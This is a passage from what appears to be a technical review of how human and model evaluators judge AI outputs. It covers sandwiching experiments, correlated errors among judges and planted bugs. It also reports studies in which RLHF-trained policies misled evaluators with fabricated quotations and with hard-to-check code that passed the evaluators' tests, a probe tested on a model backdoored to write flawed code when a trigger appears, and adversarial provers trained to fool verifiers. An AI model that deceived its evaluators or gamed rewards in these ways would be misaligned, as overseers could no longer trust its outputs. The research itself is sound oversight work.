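Specialists usually provide the labels when a task needs knowledge that most people don't have. Bowman and colleagues built an experimental design around this, following a 2021 proposal by Cotra known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than specialists. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the specialists judge at the end whether they succeeded. The same design can measure an evaluator's accuracy if the participants act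 as the evaluator and the specialists provide the gold labels.

The experiment used existing answer keys instead of live specialists. Participants answered 100 questions from QuALITY or from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in specialised subjects, with and without a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
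| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the assistant, combined by a vote weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimate for specialists (MMLU) or untimed readers (QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assisted participants scored higher than the assistant alone and higher than they did unaided, but their answers would have made poor gold labels. Even where their combined vote had maximum confidence, 19% of the MMLU answers and 12% of the QuALITY answers were wrong. Participants sometimes accepted the assistant's confident false claims on subjects they didn't know. If developers used such answers to score a model judge similar to the assistant, the judge and the labels would probably share many errors.

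These numbers come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues removed a fifth participant from each group for scoring far above the rest without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because the design needs participants who lack the relevant knowledge or skill. The 90% for MMLU is also a conjecture about how well a committee of experts would score.

Live specialists would add their own errors and costs. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' experiment had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about fifty minutes reviewing each answer, and could run the code, but they sometimes lacked knowledge of the library involved. A fifty-minute review would cost about \$17 at \$20 an hour, the minimum rate in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, and specialists usually charge more. Labeling by specialists also stops working once the policy's mistakes are too subtle for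 them to catch.

### Stronger models as reference judges

A stronger model can label many more outputs for the same money. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) used three frontier models as reference judges, the most expensive of which cost about 13 cents per task. Even a reference judge with a low error rate may be unsuitable when the evaluator is also a model, because the two may make the same mistakes.

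Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over questions. The term $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two independent models that have the same accuracies as these and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they agree on 80%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.42.

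Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not appear to explain the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

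A judge's similarity to the model it is marking also affects its verdicts. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. A reference judge that resembles the policy may therefore approve too many of its wrong outputs. The experiment compared finished models, so it does not show whether training a policy against a judge makes the two more similar.

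*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) later tested three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferred responses. Each judge was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the judges erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

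Suppose one model is the evaluator, another supplies the gold labels, and each is wrong on 8% of pairs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, and they disagree on 6.5%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 14.7%.

Adding judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. For $n$ judges with average error correlation $\bar\rho$, Hossain and colleagues calculate an effective number of independent judges,

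$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The three frontier judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges by this formula. A majority vote among them was right on 93.3% of the RewardBench pairs, barely better than a single judge. On a dataset about the safety of responses, the vote was right 68% of the time, below the judges' average accuracy of 71%.

Choosing a judge from another company does not solve the problem either. Frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as three Gemini models had with each other (0.40). Differences in capability mattered more, since a frontier judge and a smaller open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07. A frontier reference judge is therefore better suited to scoring a much weaker evaluator than to scoring another frontier model.

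Some of this correlation may come from faults in the benchmarks. If a reference label is wrong and every judge answers correctly, all of them appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation among ten open-weight judges barely changed, but those judges made real errors on more than a third of the pairs. For judges that are right over 90% of the time, a few wrong labels could account for much of their apparent error. The same objection applies to Goel and colleagues' trend, because wrong answer keys cause a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two different kinds of judge, and lists shared training, unstated marking conventions and disagreement among human raters as possible causes.

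Before relying on a reference judge, developers should run it and the evaluator on some current outputs with carefully checked labels, and count how often both are wrong. They should repeat the count at later checkpoints.

### Errors planted on purpose

Developers can insert mistakes into outputs so that they don't have to search for them. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also had to check that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. Other contractors then wrote critiques of the code, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT. Raters read the description of the bug and judged whether each critique had caught it, without knowing who had written the critique. Both models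 caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did.

A known bug also makes the labelling more consistent. Raters agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. The drawback is that writing new bugs takes work.

Planted errors are useful for tracking a policy only if evaluators miss them about as often as they miss the policy's own errors. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that planted and natural errors are quite different. In their comparison, planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find than natural bugs that a labeller had already caught in ChatGPT's answers. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs but 63% of the time on natural ones. CriticGPT, trained mostly on planted bugs, also learned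 not to mention many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs.

This comparison cannot show how closely planted bugs resemble the policy's errors in general. A person had already noticed each natural bug, so these bugs were bound to be easier for people to find. Neither set includes natural errors that nobody had noticed, which matter most for measuring false approvals.

Another experiment by McAleese and colleagues used errors closer to those the policy really makes. They sampled many solutions to difficult competition problems, ran test suites on them, and showed contractors one solution that passed and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. With enough sampling, the researchers found pairs in which people struggled to identify the correct solution, and critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not help significantly.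 So a critic that does well on planted bugs may not help much with natural errors that are hard to see. The method needs reliable tests and a lot of computation, and correct solutions that turn up only after heavy sampling may not be typical of the policy.

A fixed collection of planted errors also goes out of date as the policy changes. Developers should plant new ones in each checkpoint's outputs and, on tasks with exact checks, compare the evaluator's false positive rates on planted and natural errors. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, which might make the bugs more like the policy's usual mistakes. Even realistic planted errors can be used to measure only the false positive rate. Estimating the false negative rate requires outputs known to be correct, and an unedited output may still contain a bug.

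### A large reward model in place of human preference

There may be no answer key for which of two answers people would prefer, and people often disagree. Researchers can instead treat a large reward model as the gold standard. It labels pairs of outputs, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the smaller one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this setup in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Researchers can then get a gold score for every output at every checkpoint by running the large model.

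The gold labels in such an experiment contain no errors, because the large model's scores define what is correct, but the results may not carry over to people. Both reward models may favour long or confident answers more than people do, and a policy that exploits this would raise both scores while human approval fell. Researchers can test for this by asking people to compare outputs from early and late checkpoints. If people's agreement with the large model falls as training continues, its scores are no longer a good substitute for human preference.

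## Human evaluators before and after RLHF

Having people judge a policy's outputs before and after training takes a lot of work. Wen and colleagues used 150 hours of evaluators' time to do this on two tasks. Their ICLR 2025 paper is the main evidence that RLHF makes people worse at judging a language model's outputs. Another team has since re-run part of the training and argues that flaws in that training caused much of the effect.

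### How the study worked

In the reading task, the policy answered questions about QuALITY passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had given the most votes. The policy chose an option and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, it wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles.

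Both starting policies were small. For reading, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 example answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 solutions. They then trained the policies further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using three training rewards:

- **Task-specific reward (reading).** A reward model learned from 8,525 examples to imitate human verdicts on answers with arguments. The people who gave those verdicts had no time limit.
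- **General reward (reading).** A reward model learned from 38,716 preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts.
- **Programming reward.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork for the reading task and 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, for the programming task. Everyone first judged ten practice outputs. The researchers then removed readers with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with every argument. They also removed programmers who submitted ChatGPT-style answers or wrote careless tests. That left 35 readers and 10 programmers.

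Readers saw the passage, the question, both options and the policy's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. They earned \$3 for a correct verdict and \$1.50 for any other verdict. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Their payment also depended on their stated confidence. The interface blocked copying, so programmers couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT. Everyone answered on a five-point confidence scale.

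Wen and colleagues assigned outputs to evaluators at random. Every evaluator judged outputs from both policies without knowing which policy had produced each one. No evaluator saw the same question twice, so different people judged the two policies' answers to each question.

Each comparison used the 250 questions described earlier: 100 that both policies got right, 100 that both got wrong and 50 on which they differed. If $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the error rates in these groups, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the groups' shares of all questions, the reweighted estimate is

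$$w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + w_3 m_3.$$

The reweighting can make a few verdicts very influential. Suppose each policy is right on half the questions and their mistakes are unrelated. One would be right and the other wrong on half of all questions. The 50 questions sampled from that half would carry half the weight, so each would count four times as much as each of the other 200.

### What changed after training

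| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate, both policies wrong | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| Paired test | p = 0.003 | p = 0.003 | p = 0.049 |

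Correctness barely changed. Under the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to Wen and colleagues.

These figures also show that the increase in errors under the general reward came from wrong approvals. The error rate is the share of outputs wrongly approved plus the share wrongly rejected, and the approval gap is the first share minus the second, so the share wrongly approved is half the sum of the two measures. The error rate rose by 7.4 points and the gap by 11.2, which means wrong approvals rose by 9.3 points and wrong rejections fell by 1.9.

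The same calculation works for the other two comparisons if correctness did not change. In programming, wrong approvals rose by about 14 points and wrong rejections hardly changed. Under the task-specific reward, wrong approvals rose by about 11 points and wrong rejections by about 5, so readers also became worse at recognising correct answers.

The false positive rates come from the questions that both policies got wrong, about 100 in each comparison. With one verdict per output, a simple 95% interval for the rise is roughly 11 to 38 points under the task-specific reward, 10 to 37 under the general reward and 5 to 32 in programming. The two reading comparisons appear to share a starting policy, yet its false positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other, a gap that different questions and evaluator assignments could produce. The increases are too large to dismiss as noise of this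 size, but their exact values are uncertain.

### How an error rate can exceed one half

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two options at random.

If half of the policy's answers are correct, the error rate is the average of the false positive and false negative rates, so it exceeds 50% when evaluators approve a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones. If the 65.1% false positive rate held for all wrong answers, the false negative rate would have to be about 52%, meaning evaluators would approve 65% of the wrong answers and 48% of the correct ones.

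This may be partly because Wen and colleagues kept the wrong option that had tempted the most readers. A reader in a hurry may lean towards that option whichever answer the policy argues for, and a convincing argument for it would strengthen that tendency.

Counting "unsure" as a rejection adds errors when the policy is right and removes them when it is wrong. If every reader were unsure about every answer, the error rate would equal the share of correct answers, which was only about half for the reading policies. The rule alone therefore can't account for an error rate of 58.5%. Chance could account for some of it, since the error rate would have a standard error of about four percentage points under the weighting in the example above.

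Before RLHF, the readers were only slightly better than guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. When half the answers being judged are correct, their starting error rate of 41–43% corresponds to a Youden's $J$ of 0.14 to 0.18, where 0 is guessing. After training, $J$ would be about 0.04 under the general reward and −0.17 under the task-specific one. Three minutes is very little time for a 5,000-token passage, so the reading result describes people who were already struggling with the task.

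Programmers started out stronger, but after RLHF they did worse than if they had rejected every program. About 35% of the starting policy's programs were correct, so rejecting all of them would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The evaluators were wrong 45.7% of the time after RLHF.

### Other explanations for the rise

A few gullible evaluators could have caused the increase. To test this, Wen and colleagues subtracted each evaluator's error rate on the starting policy from the same person's rate on the trained policy. If $\bar d$ is the average of these differences, $s_d$ their standard deviation and $n$ the number of evaluators, the paired t-test uses

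$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Each evaluator is compared only with themselves, so a generally careless evaluator doesn't distort the result. In all three comparisons, most evaluators got worse. The programming result comes from only ten people, and its p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test supports generalizing to other evaluators of the same kind, but not to other samples of questions or other training runs. Each comparison used one trained policy, and repeating reinforcement learning with a different random seed can produce a policy that behaves differently.

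Evaluators could also have put less effort into judging the trained policy's outputs. Programmers spent slightly longer on these outputs and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. However, they used 540 to 558 of the 600 seconds allowed, so their times had little room to differ. Readers used the full three minutes for both policies, so their times don't show whether their effort changed. If the trained policy's arguments took longer to read, readers would have had less time to search the passage, with no change in their total time.

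The remaining check is training on true correctness, which raised false positives far less. For this check, people judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. Programmers became more confident about these programs, and their confidence matched correctness better.

### How the outputs misled people

Both reading policies invented evidence. The starting policy's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained policy argued consistently for its choice and backed it with plausible quotations. In one answer about academic publishing, it gave statistics on the economic benefits of free access and attributed them to named researchers. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

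The trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the starting policy's typically failed the first. The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to check by reading. In one pair of wrong programs, the starting policy's passed 58.3% of the full test set and the trained policy's passed 26.8%. Evaluators found the mistake in the starting policy's program because it was in a clearly separated function, but they accepted the trained policy's program after it passed all their tests.

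A policy rewarded for passing simple tests will do well on the simple tests people write, whether or not it has learned anything about people. The tangled code is harder to explain this way, because the reward depended only on the program's results.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs without human judges. They used a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The original method compares the activations for a true and a false statement, then checks where an output's activations fall along the line between them. An earlier team had used this method on a model trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the probe separated flawed from correct programs with an AUROC of 99.3%. But on the RLHF policy, even the best probe Wen and colleagues could build did little better than chance.

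A plausible reason is that the two models fail differently. The trigger switches one model into a distinct mode, and the probe can detect the switch. The RLHF policy may write a wrong program without representing it as wrong, in which case the probe would have nothing to detect. Whether or not this explanation is right, a detector that works on planted misbehaviour needs a separate test on a policy's ordinary mistakes before developers use it in place of human evaluation.

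### The re-examination

Wen and colleagues called the effect "U-Sophistry", for unintended sophistry. They contrasted it with experiments in which researchers prompt or train a model to mislead, and described their own training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They ran the study's code on the reading task with the general reward and reproduced the training result, in which the reward rose while correctness fell slightly. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

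Each of their trained policies chose one letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The starting policy released with the original code already answered B 88.5% of the time. With two options, always giving the same letter is right about half the time, and the original trained policy was right about as often.

The code suggested a cause, since it cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened version still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for about 86–88% of examples. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgment, though it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

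With so little of the story, the policy had almost no room to improve. It started out right about 52% of the time. If it answered the 12–14% of settled questions correctly and guessed the rest, it would be right about 56–57% of the time, or somewhat more if the wording of the options revealed the answer.

The reward model had even less information, because its input included the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but not the story. It could not check quotations, so it could reward an argument only for resembling arguments that people had preferred before. Training against it gave the policy an incentive to invent evidence and no signal that the evidence was false.

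Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper never mentions these restrictions. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received the shortened version. A reader could easily assume the story was left out of both lists for brevity.

In programming, the code cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit could have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read. They did not retrain the programming policy, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect in programming.

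### The corrected run and the ablation

Chandna and colleagues then trained a new reading policy with the general reward and made three changes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama-2-7B, which can take in only 4,096 tokens, with Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in 128,000. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering and the reward model received fuller instructions for judging. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose.

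Any of the three changes could have produced the improvement, so Chandna and colleagues isolated the effect of the story with an ablation, a repeat of the experiment with one part removed. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model.

| Run | Story | Model and prompts | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, re-run | Cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Old | Fell slightly |
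| Ablation | Cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | New | Stayed near chance |
| Corrected setup | Full for both | New | Rose to about 70% |

The bottom two rows differ only in access to the story, so that access explains the large gain in correctness. This supports the main criticism, because the original policy could not have learned to answer most of the questions.

The ablation does not support the stronger claim in Chandna and colleagues' summary that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking, which they define as a rising reward with falling correctness. By that definition, the hacking disappeared in the ablation even though the information was still missing. The new model or the new prompts must have removed it, unless the small fall in correctness in the original setup was partly chance. Chandna and colleagues did not test the model and the prompts separately,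 because each run with long stories needed eight A100 graphics processors for about three days.

Their definition also leaves out the outcome that matters most for human evaluators, which is whether people approve more of the wrong answers. That was the main finding of the original comparison, where correctness fell by only 1.8 points. In the ablation, correctness was near chance, so many answers were wrong. Some of those may have become more convincing, but nobody asked people to judge them.

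The corrected run leaves the same question open. Its policy is still wrong on 28% of questions, and people might catch those errors less often than the starting policy's, because training may have removed the obvious mistakes first. Chandna and colleagues argue that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, and Wen and colleagues reason similarly. If they are right, persuasion that looks deliberate would be less likely in the corrected run, but the remaining errors would not be easier to see.

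### The reply on intent and realism

The December 2025 post that first presented the re-examination included a reply from the original team. They said they had built the flaws into the reward on purpose, to simulate imperfect supervision. They described the policies as model organisms, meaning models created to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. But they had not prompted the policies to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. In their view, using a reward that a policy can exploit does not make the resulting deception of people intentional.

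This is a reasonable use of "unintended". The human evaluators differed from the reward model, and in the reading task they could consult the story, so misleading them required more than satisfying the reward. But readers of the original paper had to decide whether the effect would arise in ordinary training, which depends less on the researchers' intentions than on how closely the setup resembles what developers do. According to the paper, the behaviour emerged from "standard, innocuous practices", which is hard to reconcile with the later description of the policies as model organisms.

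When questioned about realism, the team replied that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that leading laboratories can afford to train on long texts but many other companies may not be able to. They had hidden the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer, and because earlier experiments on AI debate had restricted judges in a similar way.

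Shortened inputs may well be common, but a developer who noticed that seven out of eight training questions had become unanswerable would probably fix the problem. The argument about limited time is weaker, because the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. According to Chandna and colleagues, judges in the earlier work also had other information, including a tool that confirmed whether a quotation came from the story. Such a check would have penalised the fabricated quotations that the trained policy learned to write. Even a person with three minutes can look up one quotation, which the reward model could not do.

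### Which conclusions survive

The measured decline in human accuracy still holds, because the re-examination does not show that the evaluators had the wrong materials, that the labels were wrong or that the verdicts were miscounted. Under these time limits, people approved more of the wrong outputs from these trained policies.

The claim that standard RLHF caused the decline does not hold for the reading task, because the reward model had no access to the evidence and the policy was given only a small part of it. The result is better read as showing what happens when training rewards persuasive arguments and gives the policy almost no way to determine the correct answer. It may still apply to developers who use a reward model to score claims about documents it was not given.

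The programming task gives better evidence about the cause. Its reward measured part of what makes a program correct and tracked human verdicts closely, and the policy received most problem descriptions in full. Training on the full set of tests removed much of the rise in false positives, which suggests that the weak reward was a cause. However, this result comes from ten evaluators and one trained policy, and nobody has repeated the training without the length limits.

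Neither task provides much evidence of how general the effect is. Both policies had about seven billion parameters and came from models released in 2023. Wen and colleagues tested one kind of evaluator per task and acknowledge that more or less capable people might respond differently. They also measured accuracy only at the start and end of training, so the study can't show whether it fell steadily or dropped late.

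*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some support from other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase over the baseline. In a marketplace scenario, all four kinds of misleading language measured became more common. In a test on political topics, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1%. But satisfaction ratings and counts of misleading phrases don't give an error rate against gold labels, since an evaluator may recognise a vague claim in a response and still rate it highly for good reasons.

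There appears to be no published replication with new human evaluators. The most useful one would have people judge the starting policy and the corrected policy that Chandna and colleagues trained. Until someone does this, the size of the effect under well-built RLHF is unknown, and it could be close to zero. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), who include Fluri, argue more broadly in *Position* that many studies describing misaligned models in human terms need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

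### Rules for comparing checkpoints with human evaluators

Both the strengths of the original study and the problems found later suggest how to design the next one.

Every evaluator should judge outputs from every checkpoint, and every question should appear at every checkpoint in front of different people. Statisticians call this a crossed design. For two checkpoints and 250 questions, researchers can split the evaluators into two groups:

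| | Questions 1–125 | Questions 126–250 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Starting policy | Trained policy |
| Group 2 | Trained policy | Starting policy |

A strict group or a hard block of questions then affects both policies equally. Researchers should shuffle the outputs within each group's workload, because if people judged all the starting policy's outputs first, fatigue or practice would look like an effect of training. Comparing more checkpoints requires more groups, each seeing a different checkpoint for each block of questions.

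Evaluators should not know which checkpoint wrote an output, but hiding the label may not be enough. In the publishing example above, the trained policy's answer consisted largely of long quotations while the starting policy's contained none, so an attentive evaluator could learn to tell the two policies apart. Researchers can ask evaluators at the end to guess which outputs came from the same source, then report how often the guesses were right. Removing the stylistic differences would be a mistake, because style may be part of what misleads people.

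Screening evaluators can also bias the comparison. If the practice outputs all come from the starting policy, researchers who keep only the people who judge those outputs well will select evaluators skilled at catching that policy's errors. Those people may then seem less accurate on outputs from a later checkpoint. The practice set should contain equal numbers of outputs from every checkpoint, and researchers should report how many people they removed and why.

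Time spent doesn't measure effort well if nearly everyone uses all the time allowed, so researchers should use a pilot to set a limit that most people don't reach. They can also record how many tests people write, how often they open the source document and how long each output is. Giving a second group much more time would show whether accuracy declines because evaluators are rushed. If accuracy recovers with an hour per output, developers can fix the problem by paying evaluators to spend longer.

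The analysis should allow for variation among both evaluators and questions. A paired t-test handles the evaluators. To handle both, researchers can fit a model to the verdicts on wrong outputs:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{approve})}{1-P(\text{approve})} = \alpha + \beta_k + u_i + v_j.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the approval rate at the starting checkpoint, and $\beta_k$ is the change from there at checkpoint $k$. The term $u_i$ accounts for how lenient evaluator $i$ is, and $v_j$ for how easily question $j$ fools people. A positive $\beta_k$ means the same evaluator, on the same question, is more likely to approve a wrong output from checkpoint $k$ than from the starting one. Fitting the same model to correct outputs measures changes in false rejections.

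The study also needs enough wrong outputs. If verdicts are independent, 64 wrong outputs per checkpoint give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 41% to 65%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% with the same probability takes about 385 per checkpoint. Wrong outputs become harder to collect as the policy improves. When 72% of outputs are correct, researchers must sample nearly 1,400 to find 385 wrong ones, and more if they want questions that both checkpoints get wrong.

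Before hiring evaluators, researchers should read the exact text that reaches the policy and the reward model, count how many inputs the software has cut short, and test whether a capable reader could answer from what remains. Counting how often the policy gives each answer letter takes minutes and would have revealed the pattern in the reading policy's answers. Researchers should also do two kinds of control run. One uses true correctness as the reward, to separate the effect of a flawed reward from the effect of improvement. The other repeats the main training with a different random seed, because testing a single trained policy can't show whether it was typical, even with a hundred evaluators.

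## Judge accuracy at several checkpoints when models are trained to be checked

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy only before and after training. Other researchers have measured judges at more points during training, with different rewards for the policy, and the direction of change differs. People found one policy's solutions harder to judge as it was trained only to be correct, but a model judge became more accurate as debaters were trained to beat each other.

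### Training a policy to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a policy (the "prover") from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to grade-school math problems that a much smaller judge model (the "verifier") could check. Pretraining the judge took about a thousandth as much compute as pretraining the policy.

At the start of each training round, the judge learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers. The policy then trains against that judge in two roles, helpful and adversarial, which are assigned by prompt. It earns reward for solutions that the judge scores highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role or wrong in the adversarial role. Solutions from both roles go into the judge's training data for the next round, so the next judge trains on the kinds of errors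 that fooled this one. Both models restart from their original weights every round, and only the judge's data change.

Kirchner and colleagues want the judge to accept the helpful role's correct solutions (completeness) and to reject wrong solutions from any policy of the same kind (soundness). Soundness is stricter than a low false positive rate on current outputs, because it also covers errors that the policy could learn to make. No set of tests can fully establish soundness. As a partial test, the researchers trained new adversarial policies against the judges from five rounds and counted the training steps needed to fool each judge. Judges from later rounds generally took more steps to fool, as did larger judges. But a judge as large as the policy did not become more robust, and training was unstable when the judge had a ten-thousandth of the policy's computation.

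### What people could still check

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether this training also helps people by giving 75 people 45 seconds per solution to say whether it was correct. They collected 15,983 verdicts and excluded four people who did no better than chance. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from every checkpoint, so the policy's own improvement could not raise the measured accuracy. This balance required problems for which the policy had produced both a correct and a wrong solution. In each round, about a third of problems lacked one or the other even with 128 attempts, so the results leave out the problems that were easiest and hardest for the policy.

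OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a policy trained, for comparison, with correctness as its only goal. People judged its solutions at the start of training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps, and became noticeably slower and less accurate. The policy had begun to solve each problem several ways within one solution, and its later text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Accuracy fell most on problems that the policy could not solve reliably.

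Some of these errors may be due to the scoring. The automatic labels depended on the final answer, but people were instructed to judge the solution. Someone who rejected a garbled solution with the right final answer would have been marked wrong, even if the objection was reasonable.

Under checkability training, people judged the helpful role's solutions at the last checkpoint of each round. Their accuracy and speed improved over the rounds, and by the end they judged these solutions about as well as they judged the starting policy's. Their accuracy must therefore have been below that level after the early rounds, and comparing only the starting policy with the final checkpoint would have missed this drop.

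Kirchner and colleagues plot human accuracy but don't state the values in the text. If the verdicts were split equally among the roughly eight checkpoints, each checkpoint would have about 2,000, and a simple 95% interval would be roughly two percentage points either side of the estimate. The real uncertainty is greater, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other and people judged only one training run for each reward.

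Models trained to be checked perform worse on the task itself than models trained only for correctness. According to OpenAI, their gain in problem-solving was half as large. A later method avoids most of this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the judge. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and 56.9% were still correct after rewriting. A model trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' reached 22.3%, up from 9.6% for the untrained model. Nobody has yet tested whether people can check the rewritten solutions.

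Kirchner and colleagues also report that people became worse at judging solutions from the adversarial role, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with ten people. The participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice could have hidden part of the decline, or fatigue could have exaggerated it. The same pilot included a policy rewarded only for a high score from the judge, which is the closest of these rewards to ordinary RLHF. Human accuracy for this policy did not change significantly over three rounds, but a pilot this small could easily miss a moderate change.

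### Debate compared with a single adviser

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Consultancy is closer than debate to RLHF, where nobody presents the opposing case.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made models more persuasive without training them. They sampled several arguments and kept the one another model rated most convincing, and in some cases also revised arguments after criticism. This produced 20 debaters of different strengths. The questions were about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The judge could not read the stories, but a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy rose with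 the debaters' strength. But when a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy fell as advisers became more persuasive, because those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones.

Khan and colleagues also tested people, but only with a strong version of GPT-4-Turbo making the arguments. People chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after consulting an adviser, compared with 76% and 54% for model judges. The 21 people gave 953 verdicts across four formats, two of which let them question the models. If the verdicts were split equally, each format would have about 240, giving a margin of error of four or five percentage points. The advantage of debate is therefore fairly secure, but the results don't show how human accuracy changes as debaters improve.

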